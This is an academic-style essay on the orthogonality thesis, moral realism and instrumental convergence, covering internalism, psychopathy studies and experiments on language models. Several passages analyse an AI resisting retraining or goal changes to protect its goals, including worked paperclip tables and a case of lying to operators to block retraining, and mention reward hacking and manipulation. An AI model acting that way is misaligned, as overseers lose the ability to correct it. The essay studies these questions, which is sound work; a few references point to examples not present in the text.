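Suppose there are reasons not to turn people into paperclips, and these reasons apply whatever anyone wants. A machine capable of this would presumably be clever enough to notice the reasons, and many people find it hard to believe that it would notice them and carry on. Häggström (2018) examined this idea in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. That framework combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as staying switched on. Häggström raised four challenges to it, including moral realism, and judged them far from conclusive.

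The argument is easiest to assess as a chain of four claims:

1. There are objective reasons, which hold whatever an agent wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know what they are.
3. Knowing them would give it a motive to act on them.
4. This motive would outweigh its other aims.

Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order has only three parts because, in his version of internalism, moral knowledge compels an agent to act, which covers both the third and fourth claims. The usual version of judgement internalism guarantees only some motivation to act.

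Similar arguments have circulated on internet forums since at least 2023. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral, because intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, these will include true moral beliefs, and moral beliefs constrain final goals. Its footnotes concede that someone who sees no general connection between moral belief and motivation can reject the argument, and that other motives could outweigh a moral one. The post also grants that it has no argument against Yudkowsky's weak form of the orthogonality thesis.

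Even if all four claims are true, people may not be safe. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what would follow if it were objectively true that we morally ought to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are probably a very inefficient way of turning matter into pleasure, so a perfectly moral superintelligence would replace us with something better at it. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

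### Where the chain can break

Williams and Street deny the first claim because they think an agent's reasons depend on its motivations or on what it values. Some realists accept the claim, but not in the form the argument needs. Parfit left open in 1984 whether reason requires everyone to care about others. If it doesn't, an AI could respond to every objective reason, including a reason to avoid its own future agony, and still have no reason to spare anyone else.

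Moral sceptics deny the second claim, and a realist might doubt it too. If McDowell is right that people learn to see some reasons through a good upbringing and not through argument, intelligence may not be enough to recognise them. The third claim conflicts with the Humean theory of motivation if the agent has no earlier desire that its new knowledge engages. Anyone who has kept reading a mystery novel while judging that they ought to be working has some evidence against the fourth.

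Bostrom notes that the Humean theory would support the orthogonality thesis by breaking the chain at the third claim, but he doesn't want to depend on it. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate by themselves:

- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.
- An agent might become as intelligent as you like without acquiring any of the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
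- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

The third possibility is the hardest to assess. A writer quoted in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, finds such a system hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as working like a belief. A system that predicts where the steel is and acts on the prediction already has something much like a belief.

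Bostrom's first possibility is more familiar. Häggström says that one of the best human approximations to a paperclip maximiser's dedication is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy the next dose. The addict may know that he shouldn't do it, and may even feel bad about it, but he gives in to the craving. A realist could reply that addiction also clouds people's judgement, so a being that saw the reasons clearly would resist. But the craving clouds his judgement because of how it affects a human brain. To rule out Bostrom's first possibility, a realist would have to show that any desire strong enough to override the agent's reasons would also make the agent worse at thinking.

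The second possibility could be true in two ways. The AI might never think about ethics, which is unlikely if it has to deal with people. Or it might think about ethics a great deal but lack whatever turns correct answers into motivating beliefs, as a tone-deaf engineer can use a meter to find which piano strings are flat without hearing that they are. Whether such an AI would know what it has reason to do depends on what we mean by "know".

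### Does judging that one ought to act always motivate?

Suppose Priya has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. She judges that she ought to go, but stays at home to watch tennis. According to judgement internalism, if she really meant her judgement, she was motivated to some degree to go, even though she was more strongly motivated to watch tennis. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation* calls this motivation "defeasible", which means that self-interest or something else can outweigh it without removing it.

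Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. They think most people who judge that they ought to keep a promise feel some pull to keep it because they care about keeping promises, and that someone who didn't care could make the same judgement and feel nothing. Humeans who think moral judgements are beliefs have some reason to agree, since on Smith's argument from direction of fit, a belief can't motivate without a desire.

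Many philosophers accept only a conditional form of internalism, on which the judgement motivates anyone who meets a further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A conditional internalist could allow that Priya sincerely judged that she ought to go even if she were too ill or exhausted to be moved by anything. The conditional view is easier to believe, but it does not support the third link in the chain by itself, because an intelligent AI might not meet the condition.

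Dung reports what specialists in metaethics said in the 2020 PhilPapers survey:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the rival view | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism or anti-realism | Realism: 65.35% | Anti-realism: 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism or externalism | Internalism: 41.18% | Externalism: 44.80% | 16.74% |

If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent of these specialists would favour both realism and internalism. The real share is probably lower, since realists are, Dung thinks, more likely than other philosophers to be externalists. The survey didn't cover moral scepticism, which Dung says plays only a minor role in current debates. The figures also don't show how many internalists hold the unconditional form, let alone Häggström's stronger version.

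### What internalism would not prevent

The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. Dung's example is a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on ethics and could give others good ethical advice, but feels no motivation to do what she says she ought to.

Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to act. R. M. Hare suggested that people like her use moral words as if in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means roughly "what people call wrong". Bromwich has argued that they aren't fully competent with moral terms.

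Dung uses this to answer the realist argument. He imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns all humans into paperclips without hesitating. Strong internalism is compatible with this case. It implies only that the AI wasn't making a sincere moral judgement when it spoke, which, as Dung says, is "not comforting". Similarly, a bachelor is unmarried by definition, but he can still get married, and we then stop calling him a bachelor.

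| View | What it implies about the unmoved AI |
|---|---|
| Strong internalism | It doesn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong. |
| Conditional internalism | It may sincerely judge this, but isn't normal or isn't fully rational. |
| Externalism | It may sincerely judge this and simply not care. |

People die in every row of this table. The three views disagree about how to describe the AI's mind.

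Someone who accepts the four-link argument could object that a superintelligence would have moral knowledge, not just the ability to produce the right sentences. But the argument needs a single sense of "know" that makes both the second and third links true. If knowing that killing is wrong requires only answering every question about killing correctly and defending those answers, a superintelligence would very probably know it but might not be moved. If knowing it also requires being moved, we can't assume that intelligence brings such knowledge.

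Dung thinks an amoralist's lack of genuine moral judgement has nothing to do with intelligence, because what is missing is a motivational role. This seems right about Hare's proposal. It is less clear about Bromwich's, on which the amoralist's understanding is faulty, because understanding is part of intelligence.

### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Philosophers have looked for real amoralists among people with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 healthy men. They gave each man 21 dilemmas. In seven the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other 14 it was personal, such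 as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

All three groups said yes to impersonal harms more often than to personal ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The psychopathic offenders also did about as well as the others on a questionnaire about the importance of things such as keeping promises and not stealing. But in a stressful test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly only in the other two groups. The psychopathic offenders seem to have reached ordinary moral verdicts with unusually little emotion.

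Fourteen men are too few to rule out a moderate difference. In 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others, the psychopathic offenders said yes more often on average, but answers within each group varied so much that this could easily be chance. Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you" do this, which invites people to predict their own behaviour rather than judge whether the act is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) suggests that the two can differ. Cima and colleagues claim in their title that psychopaths don't care, but the dilemmas didn't measure caring. They inferred that the men didn't care from their crimes and flat emotions.

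An older test had pointed the other way. *Psychopaths and blame*, by Neil Levy, explains that children as young as three think talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. In a small sample, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths often missed this distinction between conventional and moral rules. They tended to say that even breaches of convention were wrong whatever anyone in authority said. The psychopaths were prisoners, though, and may well have answered this way to make a good impression.

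Aharoni and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) by making participants choose between the two labels. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders who varied in psychopathy, and an offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts. Their study is better evidence that psychopaths can tell which acts are moral wrongs than Cima and colleagues' study, because the sample is larger and the test makes it harder to look good by condemning everything. But people could pass the test by knowing which acts others regard as morally wrong, so it can't distinguish sincere judgements from Hare's inverted-commas judgements.

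Later findings are mixed. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a meta-analysis found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* adds that someone could answer a trolley problem just by knowing that there are rules against harming people and that five is more than one. In brain imaging studies, people high in psychopathy seem to rely more on abstract reasoning to answer such questions, while other people rely more on emotion.

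An internalist can therefore say that psychopaths give the right answers without making the judgements the rest of us make. An externalist can reply that someone who reaches the right answer by abstract reasoning has still reached it. The experiments don't settle this dispute, but they support Dung's point about AI because they suggest that a person can be good at answering moral questions and still behave terribly.

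### Brain damage and depression

Other people seem to have lost moral motivation they once had. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the frontal lobes, can change how a person behaves while leaving intelligence and memory intact. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* describes a patient known as EVR, the comptroller of a home-building firm, who had a brain tumour removed. He performed normally on cognitive tests, but he lost his social tact and went bankrupt, and his wife and friends left him.

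In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies argued that such patients make moral judgements but aren't moved by them. She argued that if internalists claim that everyone who judges that they ought to act is motivated, the patients are counterexamples. If internalists add conditions to exclude the patients, their claim may be too weak to be interesting. For example, if "rational" just means "moved by one's moral judgements", it is trivial that moral judgements move rational people.

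Michael Cholbi replied that the patients might not believe what they say. They can reason that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, but perhaps they only suppose that enslaving people is wrong. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that nobody can use this reasoning to conclude that selling people is wrong without accepting that enslaving them is wrong. The patients reach that conclusion, as others do, so they must start from the same premises. Cholbi would then have to explain why an injury turned their old beliefs into suppositions with exactly the same content.

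Roskies has the stronger argument here, because the patients held ordinary moral beliefs before their injuries and nothing suggests that they forgot them. But her explanation is awkward to apply to machines, because she thinks people need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts, though not to keep or use them, just as people with damage to the hippocampus keep old memories but struggle to form new ones. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* reports on two people injured in early childhood who lacked empathy and behaved amorally as young adults. Roskies's adult patients suggest that moral knowledge can outlast moral motivation, but the childhood cases raise the question of whether anyone could gain the knowledge without ever having had the motivation. An AI that had never cared about anyone would be more like the people injured in childhood, though it might learn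 about morality in a way that humans can't.

The evidence that the patients are unmoved is also weaker than Roskies's argument requires. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, tested 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 13 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 healthy people. On each of 40 trials, participants chose whether to focus on the feelings of a child refugee in a photograph or to describe the child's appearance. The ventromedial patients chose to focus on feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the other patients and 37 per cent for the healthy group, although the researchers had expected the ventromedial patients to avoid this option. In a second task, participants chose whether to report another person's emotional reaction or their own, and the figures were 33, 33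 and 31 per cent.

These patients may be willing to attend to other people but bad at it. However, choosing a task in a laboratory requires no sacrifice, and Scheffer and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which participants overheard somebody describing a personal tragedy before a bargaining game. Most participants offered more money to partners they believed were suffering, but those with ventromedial damage did not. *Scratching the structure of moral agency*, a 2023 review, finds it unclear whether the data on these patients are enough to undermine internalism.

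Depression is a more common example. In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker argued that tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can leave people less and less motivated to seek what they still regard as good. The depressed woman who still thinks she ought to visit her sick brother fits this description. But Stocker relied on ordinary experience rather than experiments, so he can't rule out that she has a faint motivation she doesn't notice or, as Bromwich suggested, that depression has weakened her belief. Conditional internalists can also accept Stocker's description by saying that a person in this state isn't normal or fully rational.

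Depression also differs from the condition of a paperclip maximiser. A person who is too listless to visit her brother may also be too listless to cook dinner, and EVR harmed himself as well as others. The maximiser, by contrast, is extremely responsive to anything that bears on paperclips and indifferent to everything else. Among the human cases discussed, only the addict and certain psychopaths are like this. Researchers mostly study psychopaths who are in prison, so their samples probably underrepresent callous people who are very good at getting what they want.

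### Would a gap in understanding spread?

Bromwich's view of the amoralist suggests a better reply to Dung. If the AI is unmoved because it doesn't fully understand what it says about killing, that gap may cause trouble elsewhere, as gaps in understanding often do. An engineer who never grasped friction, for example, would also be baffled by brakes, tyres and matches. If moral understanding were like this, an AI without it might be too incompetent in other ways to take over the world.

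Such trouble, if it arises, is most likely to arise in dealing with people. Suppose the AI wants to buy the steel in a hospital from its manager, Ines. It has to predict which offers she would find shameful, when she would call a journalist, and whom she would trust afterwards. But someone can predict such things without sharing the values involved. For example, a historian who thinks fasting is pointless can know how a medieval monastery would have treated a monk who ate meat in Lent.

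A realist will say the comparison is unfair. If fasting is pointless, the historian isn't missing anything, whereas the AI is missing the fact that it has decisive reason not to close the hospital. But missing a fact spoils an agent's predictions only if the fact affects what happens, as friction affects how fast a car moves. Many realists, including Parfit, don't think facts about reasons cause anything in this way. On their view, an AI that knew all the causes of Ines's behaviour could predict it perfectly while overlooking every reason she has.

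Other realists think that moral facts help explain events, for example when injustice leads to a revolt. If they are right, an AI that couldn't recognise injustice might fail to predict the revolt. But it could probably predict it by learning which kinds of treatment people rebel against, without concluding that there was a reason not to treat them that way.

Another version of the reply starts from the fact that evidence is also a kind of reason. An agent that responded to no reasons couldn't form sensible beliefs, so it wouldn't be intelligent. If we respond to evidence and to suffering through the same general capacity, it might be hard to remove one response and keep the other. Railton has suggested that the two kinds of responsiveness may depend on each other as they develop. EVR's case partly fits this idea, since the injury that made him behave badly towards others also seems to have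 made him manage his own life badly.

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is unmoved by only one kind of reason, and this doesn't seem to make him any worse at weighing evidence. The claim that anyone who responds to some kinds of reasons will respond to the others may be true of human brains, where evolution has made one set of emotions serve many purposes. A realist would need evidence about systems built in other ways to extend the claim to every possible intelligent system.

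Bostrom distinguishes being less than fully rational from being bad at prediction and planning, which the reply treats as the same failing. Even if every fully rational agent would understand the moral facts and act on them, he says, an agent could predict and plan faultlessly while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires. He adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational even about means in every domain. Similarly, even if an expert safe-cracker is irrational to ignore the reasons against theft, he can still open the safe, so the bank still needs a better lock.

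A conditional internalist can therefore be right that a fully rational AI would care about what it has most reason to do. To rely on this, developers would have to know that their system is fully rational in that sense, and they can't learn that from tests of how well it predicts and plans, or even from its answers to questions about ethics.

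## Would a rational agent keep a final goal it was able to revise?

Bostrom argues that an AI unmoved by the reasons against turning people into paperclips would usually try to avoid changing its final goals later, whether by rewriting itself or by letting people retrain it. An agent is more likely to pursue its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has an instrumental reason now to prevent changes to them. He calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, so a paperclip maximiser that plans to buy steel locally will readily drop that plan if it finds cheaper steel abroad.

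### What a change of goal would cost

Suppose an AI will run a factory for ten years, and its only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. While it has this goal, it will make a million paperclips a year. Its owners propose to change the goal from paperclips to staples, and it would then make a million staples a year instead.

| Choice | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the revision | 10 million | 0 |
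| Accept it | 0 | 10 million |
| Accept it in exchange for 3 million paperclips | 3 million | 10 million |

After the revision, the AI would be just as successful by its new standards. But it has to choose now, when it cares only about the paperclips column, so it refuses. It also turns down the 3 million paperclips, though it would accept 12 million. The same reasoning applies to risks. If a software update has a one in ten chance of accidentally making the AI want staples, the expected number of paperclips after the update is:

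0.9 × 10 million + 0.1 × 0 = 9 million

The AI should therefore be willing to give up as many as a million paperclips to avoid the update.

Bostrom thinks that, for an AI that can copy itself, keeping its goals may matter more than surviving. If its goal is to make paperclips, it loses little when one machine is destroyed, as long as a copy with the same goal runs elsewhere. A machine that survived but now had the goal of making staples would no longer work towards making paperclips.

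He also lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- **Signalling.** A steel supplier that can inspect the AI's goals might deal only with agents that keep their promises for their own sake. The AI could then get more paperclips by really adopting that goal.
- **Other agents' preferences.** Others may care what the AI wants, and it may have reason to please or frustrate them.
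- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate.
- **Storage costs.** If part of a goal takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete it.

In a note, Bostrom adds the case of an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt the goal of helping the others because this would be evidence that they had adopted the goal of helping it. But it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal.

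In all these cases, the agent uses its existing goals to decide whether to change them. None of the cases requires it to discover that paperclips aren't worth making. The third exception could lead to large changes if an AI wanted to have whatever goals are best, but it would already need to have that unusual goal.

People seem much more relaxed about changes in what they want. Bostrom suggests that we often don't know exactly what our final goals are, so we want to be able to revise our beliefs about them. But he accepts that we sometimes change the goals themselves. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom explains this choice by a goal the person already has, such as becoming someone who cares about another person. A realist could say instead that the person sees that a child would be worth loving.

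### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They call instrumental rationality "means-rationality" and distinguish it from "ends-rationality", which is choosing ends for reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality, but they say that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has.

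In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal before the second. She knows this, but she paints all day without pressing the button. She stops painting on the second day, when she no longer wants a blue wall. So there seems to be no day on which she neglects a goal she has.

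The obvious reply is that Marian was irrational on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and knew she had to press the button to get one. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure you will lack the means you need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time Marian fails to paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal.

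In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic answers that this misunderstands means-irrationality, which is a failure to take the necessary means, not a failure to achieve the goal. This seems right, since luck can make a rational attempt fail or an irrational one succeed.

The wide-scope rule, the subject of Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, supports part of each side's position. Marian could satisfy it by giving up the blue wall on the first day, just as Marta could by forgetting about her gloves. So Southan and colleagues are right that the rule doesn't require anyone to keep a goal. But Marian went on intending to paint the wall, believed she had to press the button, and didn't intend to press it, which is the combination the rule forbids.

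Their exception is also hard to accept in other cases. Suppose a woman wants her house to go to her niece but never signs the will. When the house goes to someone else, she will be dead and have no goals, so she won't be failing to achieve a goal she has then. It was still irrational of her not to sign. Southan and colleagues could limit their exception to goals that an agent gives up during its life. But Marian wanted the wall to be blue, not to be blue only while she wanted it to be.

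Participants in the discussion also asked what an agent that plans ahead would do. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, V₀ the way the agent scores states now, and Vₜ the way it will score them at t. One can then describe two planners, where E stands for the expected value and Σ adds up the scores over time:

- The first maximises E[Σ V₀(sₜ)], so it judges the whole future by its present goal.
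- The second maximises E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)], so it judges each moment by the goal it will have then.

The first planner refuses to become a staple-maker. The second has no reason to refuse, but one participant notes that it would want to switch immediately to a very easy goal if it could. It might choose the goal that at least one atom exists in the universe. So a planner need not preserve its goals, but the second would be unlikely to go on making paperclips or anything else.

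An agent that looks only one step ahead might also give up its goal. If two actions would each produce ten paperclips now, and one would also make the agent want cakes instead, a paperclip-making agent would have no preference between them. If it looked two steps ahead, it would usually prefer to keep its goal, because an agent that wants cakes may not make paperclips next. The exception is when both goals would lead to the same next step.

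Southan replies that the paper isn't about particular utility functions and doesn't predict what an AI will do. Southan says that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, but that abandoning it isn't irrational. There may be other reasons to expect an AI to keep its goals, such as how people are likely to build it.

These concessions leave most of Bostrom's argument intact, because he is trying to predict what powerful agents will do. If an AI always chooses whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips, it will protect its goal, whether or not we would call it irrational for failing to do so. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the same reason to expect that a pure maximiser will never choose an action it knows will alter its utility function.

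But the prediction depends on how the agent makes decisions, not only on whether it has a final goal. One participant doubts that anything could have a goal without being disposed to bring it about. On this view, telling your boss that your goal is to finish a report when you have no desire to finish it would be more like a lie. Southan agrees that the real disagreement may be about what having a goal involves. On a looser view, an agent could pursue something for its own sake today without caring whether it happens after the agent loses interest.

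### Changing one's mind by thinking

The factory AI could protect its goal because it knew what the revision would do, but reflection might change an agent's goals without such warning. Müller and Cannon say that even a person brought up to care only about counting sand could think about this goal and revise it. They argue that anyone who denies that a general intelligence could do the same must claim that it couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't do so, would never revise them as a result, or wouldn't act on the revised ones. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them, and act on the revised ones.

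Standard formal models of AI give the agent a fixed rule for scoring outcomes and no way to revise it. But Müller and Cannon quote Vassend's remark that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities while leaving its probabilities alone. So the mathematics doesn't show that a rational agent must keep its goals. It also includes no rule for when an agent should change them, though it has one for updating probabilities.

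Dung accepts that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goal. But if it wants only paperclips, it may have no motive to change that goal, because doing so would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

Dung gives two possible explanations of why people are different. The first is that their truly final goals are basic biological drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which they don't revise either. The second is that processes independent of an AI's reasoning may determine its goals, even if such processes don't determine human goals.

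The comparison with drives fits some cases. A hunger striker can decide not to eat but can't usually decide not to be hungry. But people also want many things quite unlike food for their own sake, such as playing the cello or a friend's happiness, and they sometimes stop wanting these after thinking about them. Calling paperclips an AI's final goal doesn't tell us which kind of human want the goal would resemble.

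As Dung explains, this defence of the orthogonality thesis assumes that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to the goals the system already has. This assumption is close to Sinhababu's claim that reasoning produces new desires only from old ones, but he defended that claim only for human beings.

If that claim is false of an AI, the AI could change its goal without a prior motive to do so. It might come to care about people by thinking about them, as the grass-counter did with his lonely neighbour. An AI that expected this to happen would have a reason to avoid such thoughts, at least if it wanted only paperclips. But it might need to think about what matters to Ines to buy her hospital's steel, and it might not know in advance how this would affect it.

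### Goals that have to be worked out

It is fairly clear what counts as a paperclip. But suppose designers tell an AI to give a hospital's patients good lives, or to do whatever the wisest doctors will eventually agree on. The first goal is vague, and the second refers to something nobody has discovered yet. Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that goals like these need interpretation. Besides protecting the goal's wording, an AI would have to reason about the goal itself, as Hana did when she asked what being a good friend to Paul required.

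An AI can learn more about what makes a life good while still aiming to give people good lives, so this kind of learning is compatible with what Bostrom says about preserving goals. He also mentions that an agent may have to translate its goal into new terms if its basic picture of the world changes. For example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips might at first think of the world as made of solid objects. If it later came to think of the world as made of particles, it would have to work out which arrangements of particles are paperclips.

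But interpreting its goal may not bring an AI any closer to morality. Even an AI that starts with a promising goal, such as giving patients good lives, could interpret that goal in a way that would horrify the patients.

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) is about how AIs will interpret the values they have. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He says that a lot of philosophy consists of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, as when we ask whether our moral practices permit medical experiments on pigs. People who start from the same values might extend them differently, and there may be no objectively correct way to do it. We might still care a great deal about how an AI extends them.

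Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He separates being able to do such philosophy from being disposed to do it, much as Dung separates being able to revise a goal from having a motive to revise it. He thinks that a superintelligence will know how humans would extend their concepts, and that the main challenge is therefore getting it to extend them the same way.

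Carlsmith's main example is an AI that really doesn't want to manipulate people and has to explain a difficult choice to someone called Tomas. It can predict that Tomas will say yes if it explains the choice one way and no if it explains it another way. It can't solve this by asking him which explanation would be manipulative, because his answer will also depend on how it asks. It has to work out for itself what manipulation is. Carlsmith thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs got this wrong and systematically manipulated people. Yet each AI could sincerely say that it had never given up its goal of not manipulating anyone.

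Carlsmith thinks people can exaggerate the importance of philosophy here. It takes little sophistication to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Many philosophical mistakes also do limited harm, and an AI that is unsure what to do can often ask. But he admits in a note that reflection could lead an AI into obviously dangerous behaviour. For example, an AI committed to honesty might decide that honesty was misguided and start deceiving people.

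One reader objects that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of their ways of doing it must be wrong. Carlsmith doesn't claim that there is a single human way, and he compares the question of whose philosophy AIs should do with the question of whose values they should have. Realists, who hold that some ends are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks, have a further reason to be dissatisfied. They will want an AI's reflections to lead it to those ends, and an AI that copies human reasoning very faithfully might still miss them.

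### Doing without final goals

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer rejects the assumption that rational agents have final goals to keep or revise, and argues that rational people follow practices instead. A mathematician tries to do good mathematics, and part of what makes it good is that it tends to lead to more good mathematics. She doesn't do it just as a means to some separate result, or treat each proof as a ritual with no further point. Grietzer summarises this way of reasoning as "promote x x-ingly". For example, a person devoted to kindness tries to bring about more kindness by being kind.

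This would make a difference to how an agent protects its values. Suppose an honest AI learns that its operators are about to retrain it in a way that will make it less honest, and that it could prevent this by lying to them. An AI that wanted to maximise its lifetime honesty should tell the lie, because it would gain years of honesty in return. Grietzer instead suggests adding together two scores, one for the quality of the present action and one for the expected quality of later actions, with a lower limit on how large the second can be. If the first score can be at most 10 and the second at most 3, the AI might compare its choices like this:

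| Choice | Honesty now | Expected honesty later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to prevent the retraining | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Tell the truth and risk the retraining | 10 | 1 | 11 |

An AI that values honesty might argue against retraining that would make it less honest, but it won't lie to prevent the retraining. Bostrom's reason for preserving goals applies to this AI too, but with much less force.

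Grietzer also thinks that values of this kind are more stable, because successfully acting on them tends to strengthen them. By contrast, if a government sets up a secret police to protect democracy, the police may gradually take over. This is plausible for some practices, but it doesn't show that rational agents have no final goals. Grietzer accepts that ordinary maximisers may also be a natural type of agent. According to a note in the essay, a person who follows a practice can still be described as maximising expected utility, though the utility function would look unnatural.

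The formula also doesn't determine which practices an agent should follow. By counting carefully today, the grass-counter can get better at counting carefully tomorrow. Gibbard's Caligula could promote cruelty cruelly, by brutalising his guards until they enjoyed it as much as he does. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also promote themselves, and wants agents to bring virtues such as kindness and honesty to every practice. That requirement would exclude Caligula's way of life, but he could follow the formula perfectly without having any reason to adopt those virtues.

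## What do trained AI systems show about capability and goals?

Grietzer's account of practices and Bostrom's account of fixed goals both describe agents that someone might build, but researchers can also test existing AI systems. These tests can help show whether capability and good ends occur together in systems built as they are now. They can't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which agents are possible.

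Most leading systems are language models. Developers train a model to predict huge amounts of human text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score, or reward. Researchers cannot simply read the finished model's final goals from its internals, so they infer them from what it says and does. This means they mostly study goals in something like Armstrong's loose sense, as steady patterns in behaviour.

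### Two expectations about learning

Peter Railton claims that good ends might come with high intelligence by default, though not that every superintelligence must be moral. According to Dung, Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to the rest of the world depend on each other. For example, a girl who breaks her brother's toy and sees him cry learns about toys, her brother and what is worth avoiding, all at once. If AI systems learned this way, it would be hard to remove their moral responsiveness without seriously damaging their other abilities.

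*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models absorb human values along with knowledge from text, and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. Without such values, a system would have to evaluate more possible outcomes than any computer could. But people also write about cruelty and revenge, so a model could learn what is relevant to a blackmailer as easily as what is relevant to a nurse.

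Dung expects capability and good ends to be independent, at least under reinforcement learning. In its standard form, the designers choose a reward and the system learns to maximize it. They could train one chess program to win and another to lose as quickly as possible. Systems also become very good at collecting rewards that don't match what their designers wanted. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points.

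Dung mentions some limits. If the reward is too rare, the system may never learn anything. It is an open question whether training on just any reward could produce the ability to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. Language models learn a great deal by predicting text, before they receive any reward. The video game systems are therefore good evidence about narrow skills but weaker evidence about general intelligence.

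If Railton is right, we might expect more capable models to behave better. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report growing evidence that the more capable models now in use agree better with human moral intuitions. But they think this is largely because developers work hard to train them to agree. They say capable models without this training, or with its effects removed, don't show the same agreement.

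A better test is to change a model's behaviour and see what happens to its abilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed extra training to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the bad behaviour, even on a test the agents hadn't used to develop them, and largely preserved general ability. So a model can become more honest without becoming much more or less capable. This supports independence, but it doesn't directly test Railton's prediction about what a model would lose if someone removed its good behaviour.

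### More coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have consistent preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever option came first.

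They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility varies. The probability that a model prefers x to y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The function Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. The probability is 1/2 when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as the gap in favour of x grows.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of options produced circular preferences, like the professor's among contracts. Random answers would produce them a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular.

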